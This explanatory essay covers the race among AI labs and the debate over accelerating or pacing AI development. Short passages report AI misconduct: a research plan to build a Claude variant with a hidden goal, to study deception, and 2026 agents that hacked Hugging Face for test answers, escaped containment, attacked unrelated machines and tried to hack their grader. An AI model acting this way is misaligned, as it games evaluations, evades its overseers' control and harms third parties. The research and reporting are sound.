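# The race to build AI that benefits humanity: the arguments for and against

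## How the race to build beneficial AI began

In April 2021 Chris Anderson, the head of the media organisation TED, interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, for the first episode of a new podcast season. TED published the interview as *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), and it has drawn more than a million views. In the podcast listing, the producers wrote that people fear AI because of the unintended harm already caused by platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and because of the danger of creating technology that nobody can control. They introduced Altman as someone who thought AI could make the future better for everyone, and whose company had an "unusual new business model" for achieving this.

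The race in the title is among a handful of companies, known in the field as labs, that train their own advanced AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say that AI could greatly improve human life and that it could also end in catastrophe. The founders of all three stated a concern for safety at or near the start. Two of the three founding groups started their labs partly because they did not trust an existing lab with the technology, and each new lab added a competitor to the race.

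### DeepMind, then OpenAI

The first company in the race was DeepMind. Shane Legg, a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, met Demis Hassabis there in 2009, and the two founded the company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. TIME describes their mission as solving intelligence by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across intellectual work in general, and then applying it to humanity's problems. Legg went on to lead the team that tries to make sure such systems behave as their creators intend. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

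Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. A single project with no rivals can take its time. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which quotes Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI ended that hope. DeepMind had invited Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him".

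Altman had his own reasons for wanting another lab. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. That same year he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* pairs this with Musk's worry, recorded by two of his co-founders, that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Years later, Musk described OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google" in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). The private emails are better evidence of motive than any launch announcement,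 and they show fear of a particular rival at least as clearly as fear of the technology.

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI publicly introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the people running it are not obliged to make money for investors. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Researchers would publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

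They had also planned a safeguard. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The founders' public announcement showed some of the same caution. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, includes a copy in which they wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", though the text on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible".

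Competition began before OpenAI had built anything. Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it.

### A company with a ceiling on profit

Donations turned out to be too small to fund OpenAI's work. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems were those that used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the years ahead. Many of its corporate rivals had an advantage because they belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, had also reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. OpenAI attributed this to a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work, while Fortune later attributed it to a power struggle.

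OpenAI responded with a business model that TED would call unusual. It set up a second entity, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and offer employees something like start-up shares, but it capped what either group could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and returns above the cap belonged to the original nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the cap once that money has generated $1 billion. If the investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

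A ceiling that high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale. OpenAI expected this, and wrote that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Without such success, investors in OpenAI stood to gain much as they would from any other start-up, and TechCrunch reported worries that the change would leave the lab no different from its competitors. The cap later came down, with OpenAI negotiating it separately with each later investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the history of the cap, Altman said in 2021 that it was down to "single digits".

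The cap determined only how profits were divided. The nonprofit's board kept control over decisions, and OpenAI added rules to protect that control. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns. The Charter is a statement of principles that includes a pledge to merge with another project rather than race it. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring that it completed in 2025.

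The 2019 announcement also briefly listed what could go wrong with AGI. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert working systems, or the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. Only the first is a fault in the machine itself, so the term "AI risk" covers different kinds of problems.

### Anthropic and the years after

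By the time Altman spoke to Anderson, several of his former colleagues had left to start a rival, Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they said they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. On 28 May, a few weeks after the TED interview, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei president. The company planned to spend the money on making large AI systems more reliable, easier to steer and easier for researchers to interpret.

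Anthropic chose a different structure from OpenAI's. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its founding documents. Willison (2026) found the earliest version of this purpose, from 2021, which commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The founders explained their motives two years later in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They wrote that the impact of AI might compare with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". They also conceded that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong.

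In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training a chatbot, Claude, that was more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told the magazine he suspected his decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Musk, who by then complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-maximising company controlled by Microsoft, launched a competing chatbot, Grok.

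The sums have grown much larger since then. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Its draft prospectus devoted 80 of 261 pages to risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The published version uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and warns that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

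### Terms, and where AI stands

In debates about this race, "the frontier" means both the most capable AI that exists at a given time and the work of building something stronger. The frontier moves fast. Claude 3 was by some measures the best model available to the public when Anthropic released it in March 2024, but a lab that offered nothing better today would be far behind.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers and programmers at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Reporters often use the word more loosely. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes it as the point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence. According to The Straits Times'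 *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Anthropic prefers the term "Powerful AI" in its prospectus, for systems that can surpass top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains and run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. One way to study it is to build a misaligned system deliberately. In 2023 Vox reported on a plan by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to create a version of Claude with two goals. Users would know about the first, giving helpful and harmless answers, but not the second, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to find out whether standard training, in which people's judgments of a model's answers shape its behaviour, would remove the hidden goal. His colleague Jared Kaplan thought the deception might disappear simply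 because it was inefficient. Neither knew what would happen, and they thought the way to find out was to build the model.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A limited example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of the network meant to contain them. Containment failed only for a time, whereas people worry most about losing control permanently.

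Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. A simple case is a model that writes the code for training the next model. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Singh (2026) quotes this remark in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, along with Amodei's warning that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not.

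As of December 2026, the best models, working alone or in large teams of agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the leading labs' code.

Even the heads of the leading labs now want a slower pace, but people disagree about who should build powerful AI, and when. Some want society to build it soon because of how it could improve human life. Others want the most careful labs to stay at the front, where they can influence how everyone else builds it. Still others want every lab to stop work on stronger systems until researchers know how to control them. And many people, often with Facebook and YouTube in mind, think the public should not rely on any AI company to police itself.

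## The case for building powerful AI soon

People who want society to build powerful AI soon make three main arguments. Delay means losing lives that AI could save and wealth that it could create. If the United States holds back, a rival state, by which they usually mean China, will build the technology anyway. And safety rules protect the largest AI companies from competition and make useful work slower and more expensive.

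The most committed supporters call themselves accelerationists. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, an article on the factions of Silicon Valley, dates the movement to 2022, when several anonymous X accounts launched "effective accelerationism". The name parodied effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure how to do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as one of its main causes. Forbes later identified the person behind one account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists the ideas of existential risk and tech ethics as enemies. David Sacks, another investor, took these ideas into the White House as President Trump's adviser on AI.

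### Lives and wealth

Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, makes a calmer version of the argument. In a passage that Haggstrom, a critic, quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and calculates how much risk would be worth taking. By this comparison, delay helps only if superintelligence is becoming safer to develop.

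Those deaths total about 62 million a year. Delaying powerful AI by a year would lead to that many deaths only if AI could prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, so the argument depends on how much AI could do for medicine, and how quickly.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most detailed answer in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI models that do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing lab robots or human staff. He predicts they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

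This estimate depends on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system it comes from since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If what they lacked was a good idea, a much larger number of talented researchers might have found it years earlier. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

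In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he had described the results arriving in 7 to 12 years if AI advanced quickly, so both forecasts point to the years from 2031 to 2036. He also has personal reasons to care about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Yet he asks the industry to slow down in the same essay, so a person can believe in the benefits without wanting AI built as fast as possible.

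In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to push the cost of many kinds of labour towards zero, and the price of goods down with it. He proposed taxing large companies and land and sharing the money among all American adults, who he thought might each receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, incomes would rise more than fifty-fold in 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, which describes the economist Charles Jones's attempt to work out how much danger people would accept in return for such gains.

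### What AI has delivered so far

The medical benefits researchers have measured are much smaller than those Amodei predicts. Some of the best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned the women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by pairs of radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

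The trial has not shown that AI saved lives. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain a difference of that size. The software is also a specialised tool for reading mammograms. It gives hospitals a good reason to use AI, but little reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because a country can use tools like this without building superintelligence.

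A result OpenAI published in November 2026 is more relevant to Amodei's forecast because it involves general-purpose models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported that its models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task scientists usually give to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests showed signs that the proteins attached to all five chosen targets, although specialised models had helped supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News (2026). This is a useful early step because many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, but a protein that does so in a laboratory is still years away from being a medicine.

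### Whether more intelligence would speed up medicine

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI in Science* that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

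If a new drug took three years to discover and seven to test, AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total only from ten years to 7.3. Even instant discovery would leave seven years of testing. To bring each new drug to patients ten times sooner, AI would also have to make the tests much shorter.

Amodei anticipated much of this objection. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow and researchers have to repeat experiments. But researchers can develop hundreds of drugs at once, even though fixed waiting times limit how soon any one drug can arrive.

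Amodei also argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to tell its effect apart from chance. A more effective drug needs a smaller trial, and doubling the effect generally cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks AI might shorten testing further by producing cell models, animal models or simulations that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people.

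The vaccines are a favourable example because so many people catch the disease during a pandemic that a trial can count enough cases within months. Trials of drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease take longer because researchers have to wait for the disease to appear. The Swedish screening trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. Better software could not have shortened the wait to see which women would develop cancer before their next screening. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing face the same problem, because ageing takes decades.

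The survey does not refute his forecast, because he was describing AI that runs experiments as well as suggesting them, and most scientists do not have that yet. A large speed-up in medicine looks plausible, but a tenfold one seems to require treatments that work far better than most of today's drugs, or a reliable substitute for much of the testing in people. Governments could also ease the bottleneck now, without a stronger AI model, by paying for more laboratories and making trials less bureaucratic.

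### A rival will build it anyway

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He accepted that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

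If another country will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint changes who controls it but does not prevent the danger. Altman used the same reasoning about Google before OpenAI existed. Amodei accepts much of it too. In September he wrote that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". On 30 November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for that reason, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He disagrees with Trump about how much time the United States can take for safety.

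Whether the United States could slow down without losing its position to China depends on the size of its lead. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks China is far enough behind that it could. But The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap, and China's government has rejected a slowdown. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In November Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. The United States could probably wait once and keep its lead. If American labs had to wait before every new generation and Chinese labs did not, the lead might disappear.

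A government can also protect a lead by slowing its rival. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" from the United States and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He noted that China would then make its own.

A bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the winner will be able to control what it has built. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. Trump rejects that possibility. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in a phone call to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference. Huang also considers the risks overblown, and his company sells the chips that AI labs use. Trump's case depends heavily on his confidence, because someone who sees even a modest chance of losing control would judge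 the race very differently.

### Rules that protect the biggest companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules or officials meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The article warns that safety audits could have a similar effect in AI, because their cost is roughly fixed. If an audit cost $10 million, a company with Anthropic's revenue would hardly notice, but the expense could bankrupt a start-up.

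Sacks has made this argument for more than a year. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He expected similar queues for models and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. When Amodei set out proposals for a law on 30 November, Sacks replied that they imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

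His most specific complaint is about which models a law would cover. Sacks says that Anthropic's lobbyists want it to apply to any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article that raises similar suspicions. Sacks argues that under the proposed threshold, a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size would take on the same duties as a giant company.

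Anthropic denies that it is trying to shut out competitors and points to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported. Safety advocates add that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A higher threshold would address much of Sacks's complaint while still covering the leading labs, but it would go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation.

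Trump and Sacks disagree about what regulation would do to the leading labs. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the rules would make those companies more secure. The effect depends on the rule, since strict limits on training could hurt the leading labs while expensive paperwork could help them. Neither man's claim is a good reason to reject all regulation.

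### Where supporters stand now

Trump's record is less consistent than his slogans. In January 2025 he revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. But that same month, his administration banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration used export control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety.

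His language has changed too. In September he called fears about AI "a hoax", but on 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" and that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he gave no details. He has not accepted binding rules at home. The accord he and the heads of the big AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

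Sacks told CBS News in September that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He objects to the government making AI companies slow down, but not to their doing so voluntarily. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission because they already lead the field, and that the risk of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack gives them a commercial reason to be careful.

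He suggested that the two companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law. Without one, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking that law. Each company could slow down alone, but it would then have to trust the other to do the same.

Supporters of rapid AI development are also well funded. Xataka reports that a political fund backed by Andreessen's investment firm and by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has raised more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, while Anthropic put $20 million into the other side. Brockman's position has become harder to describe, because on 30 November he and Altman published a memo that argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

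Some accelerationists have started to argue for slowing down on accelerationist grounds. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

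## The case for careful labs at the front of the race

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the accelerationists that somebody would build powerful AI whatever anyone else did. They also thought it could end in catastrophe, and concluded that people who worry about the danger should help to build the most capable models. Their argument has three premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not any particular careful developer takes part.
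2. How developers build it changes how dangerous it is.
3. A developer at the frontier can do safety research, set norms for the industry and inform lawmakers in ways that an outsider cannot.

If all three are true, they say, a careful developer should be at the frontier.

### What the argument depends on

The case for a careful lab building powerful AI depends on the claim that someone will build it anyway. If nobody else would, the lab would be creating the danger it hoped to reduce. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Anthropic made the same claim that month in its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history*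 (2026), the company admitted that it was in a "peculiar position" because it was developing a technology it considered potentially very dangerous.

"Nearly as fast" implies that holding back would gain some time. It might gain more today than it would have in a crowded field. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. A race with two leaders could slow noticeably if one of them dropped out.

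The case for careful labs also depends on their being able to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can change the chance of disaster, which some people imagined was fixed when Amodei entered the field. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

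How much a careful lab can achieve depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities. Existing methods might already be nearly good enough, in which case a careful lab matters less because catastrophe is unlikely anyway. Alignment might be difficult but solvable with a large scientific effort. Or it might be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic wrote that its job would be to gather evidence of the danger and sound the alarm. The case for a careful lab is strongest if the problem is difficult but solvable. Anthropic also warned that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed.

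Anthropic gave several reasons why careful researchers would need to train frontier models themselves, rather than only study smaller models or someone else's. Some of the most serious faults might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow, and they might need a large model to produce convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

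These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for them to start a company that builds such models. Amodei now wants every leading lab to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access. If that works, an outsider could study the most capable models without adding another competitor to the race. The outsider would still need the lab's permission and could not decide how the lab trains its next model.

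A frontier lab can also warn lawmakers about a danger before anyone else has seen it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws persuaded him that the risks had become undeniable. By then, Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. But a lab that informs lawmakers also has a commercial interest in the rules they write. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic had previously used arguments for light regulation against SB 1047, a California bill he thought was already narrow.

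### The race to the top

A safer lab does little good if its rivals build dangerous systems at the same time. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practice pushes the others to match it. He contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts safety work because its rivals might. His argument depends on the third premise, especially the claim that a frontier lab can set norms.

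A careful lab can publish its safety methods, which other companies can then adopt without paying to develop them. Since its early days, Anthropic has invested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that this research had no commercial value for about four years, and that the company published all of it so that others could benefit.

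Some safety methods also make products better, which gives rivals a stronger reason to adopt them. For example, training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved. Anthropic counts this as safety research but acknowledges that safety researchers have long argued over whether it is. Publishing such a method could also help a competitor move faster.

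Amodei's most specific example concerns recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because they admired something responsible it had done, which he calls X. When one of them accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few people have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. They have good reason to listen, because top engineers are expensive to replace. Anthropic's competitors have offered some of them eight- or nine-figure salaries, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

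Competition for recruits pushes labs toward safety only as long as enough skilled people care about safety and say so honestly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. This could give other companies a false impression of what recruits want, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

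Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. For instance, if a bank chose a model because its supplier had tested it more thoroughly, other suppliers would have a commercial reason to improve their own tests.

Labs can also publish detailed accounts of the risks their models pose. These reports help the public and lawmakers oversee the whole industry, so they can be useful even if no rival copies them. thezvi has found that reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, often reveal things that are embarrassing for the lab or very alarming. But he doubts that a law could specify such a report so that an unwilling company could not game it.

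The best-known case of labs following one another is the responsible scaling policy, under which a lab adds stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic adopted one first, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. The timing fits his account, but Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similar policies.

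A more recent example is harder to explain that way. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman responded directly to his essay, publicly agreeing with him about pacing and saying OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei wants more than a promise from a rival, however, and thezvi reports that neither company has yet given its evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests.

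### Influence without winning

In a race to the top, a careful lab succeeds if its rivals adopt its practices, even if one of them reaches superintelligence first. Amodei says the term does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", although people often assume that a careful lab wants to reach superintelligence first and keep it out of worse hands.

He admits that the two are hard to separate in practice. A leading lab can do more to raise the others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field", because rivals try to match its models as well as its safety practices. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. One example he gives is delaying the first Claude by about six months.

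In a footnote, Amodei adds that a lab that is behind can still influence its rivals, though less powerfully. Thezvi thinks this makes Anthropic's strategy look worse, because the company has less reason to push the frontier forward if it could encourage good practice from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so rivals who matched them would still be building something dangerous. Amodei's argument works only if better practice across the industry does more good than a faster race does harm, which does not follow from any of the three premises.

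### How the labs' versions differ

OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

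This pledge fits the argument, because a developer whose real aim is a good outcome should not mind who achieves it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which calls on OpenAI to keep to its founding purpose, quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman as saying that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. The company has since shifted its emphasis. Its 2018 Charter mentioned AGI 12 times, while its 2026 principles mention it twice, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

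Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they did not think its leaders were taking safety seriously enough, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. He described the following years as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI. Anthropic expected its rivals to keep developing AI, so it put more weight on changing how they behaved. It also tried to limit how much it helped them. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field.

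Hassabis's original plan for DeepMind, a single team without rivals, would have left nobody to influence and no race to win. Since that plan failed, Google DeepMind has had to compete like the others. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Hassabis endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

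Amodei opposed the AI pause that people proposed in 2023 because he thought it would be useless. In January 2026 he also thought a slowdown was impossible. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back.

In 2023, Amodei objected to slowing down by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not learn much about those problems by studying them. He later wrote that slowing down to address the risks felt like trying to understand human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

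By September 2026 Amodei thought researchers had plenty to study, and he pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Developers can now examine failures like these, change how they train a model, and test whether the change works. Amodei argues that the industry could greatly reduce the danger if it had even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. According to Mint, the work he has in mind includes alignment, interpretability, better testing and more careful day-to-day operations.

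Amodei also thinks time is running short. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The French journal Le Grand Continent treated the essay as a change of direction. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts it with Amodei's statement in January that a slowdown was impossible. Puel also notes that Anthropic was the first lab to commit to acting without waiting for its rivals, although the measures it promised were modest. The company committed to embedded evaluators but did not promise to slow down alone.

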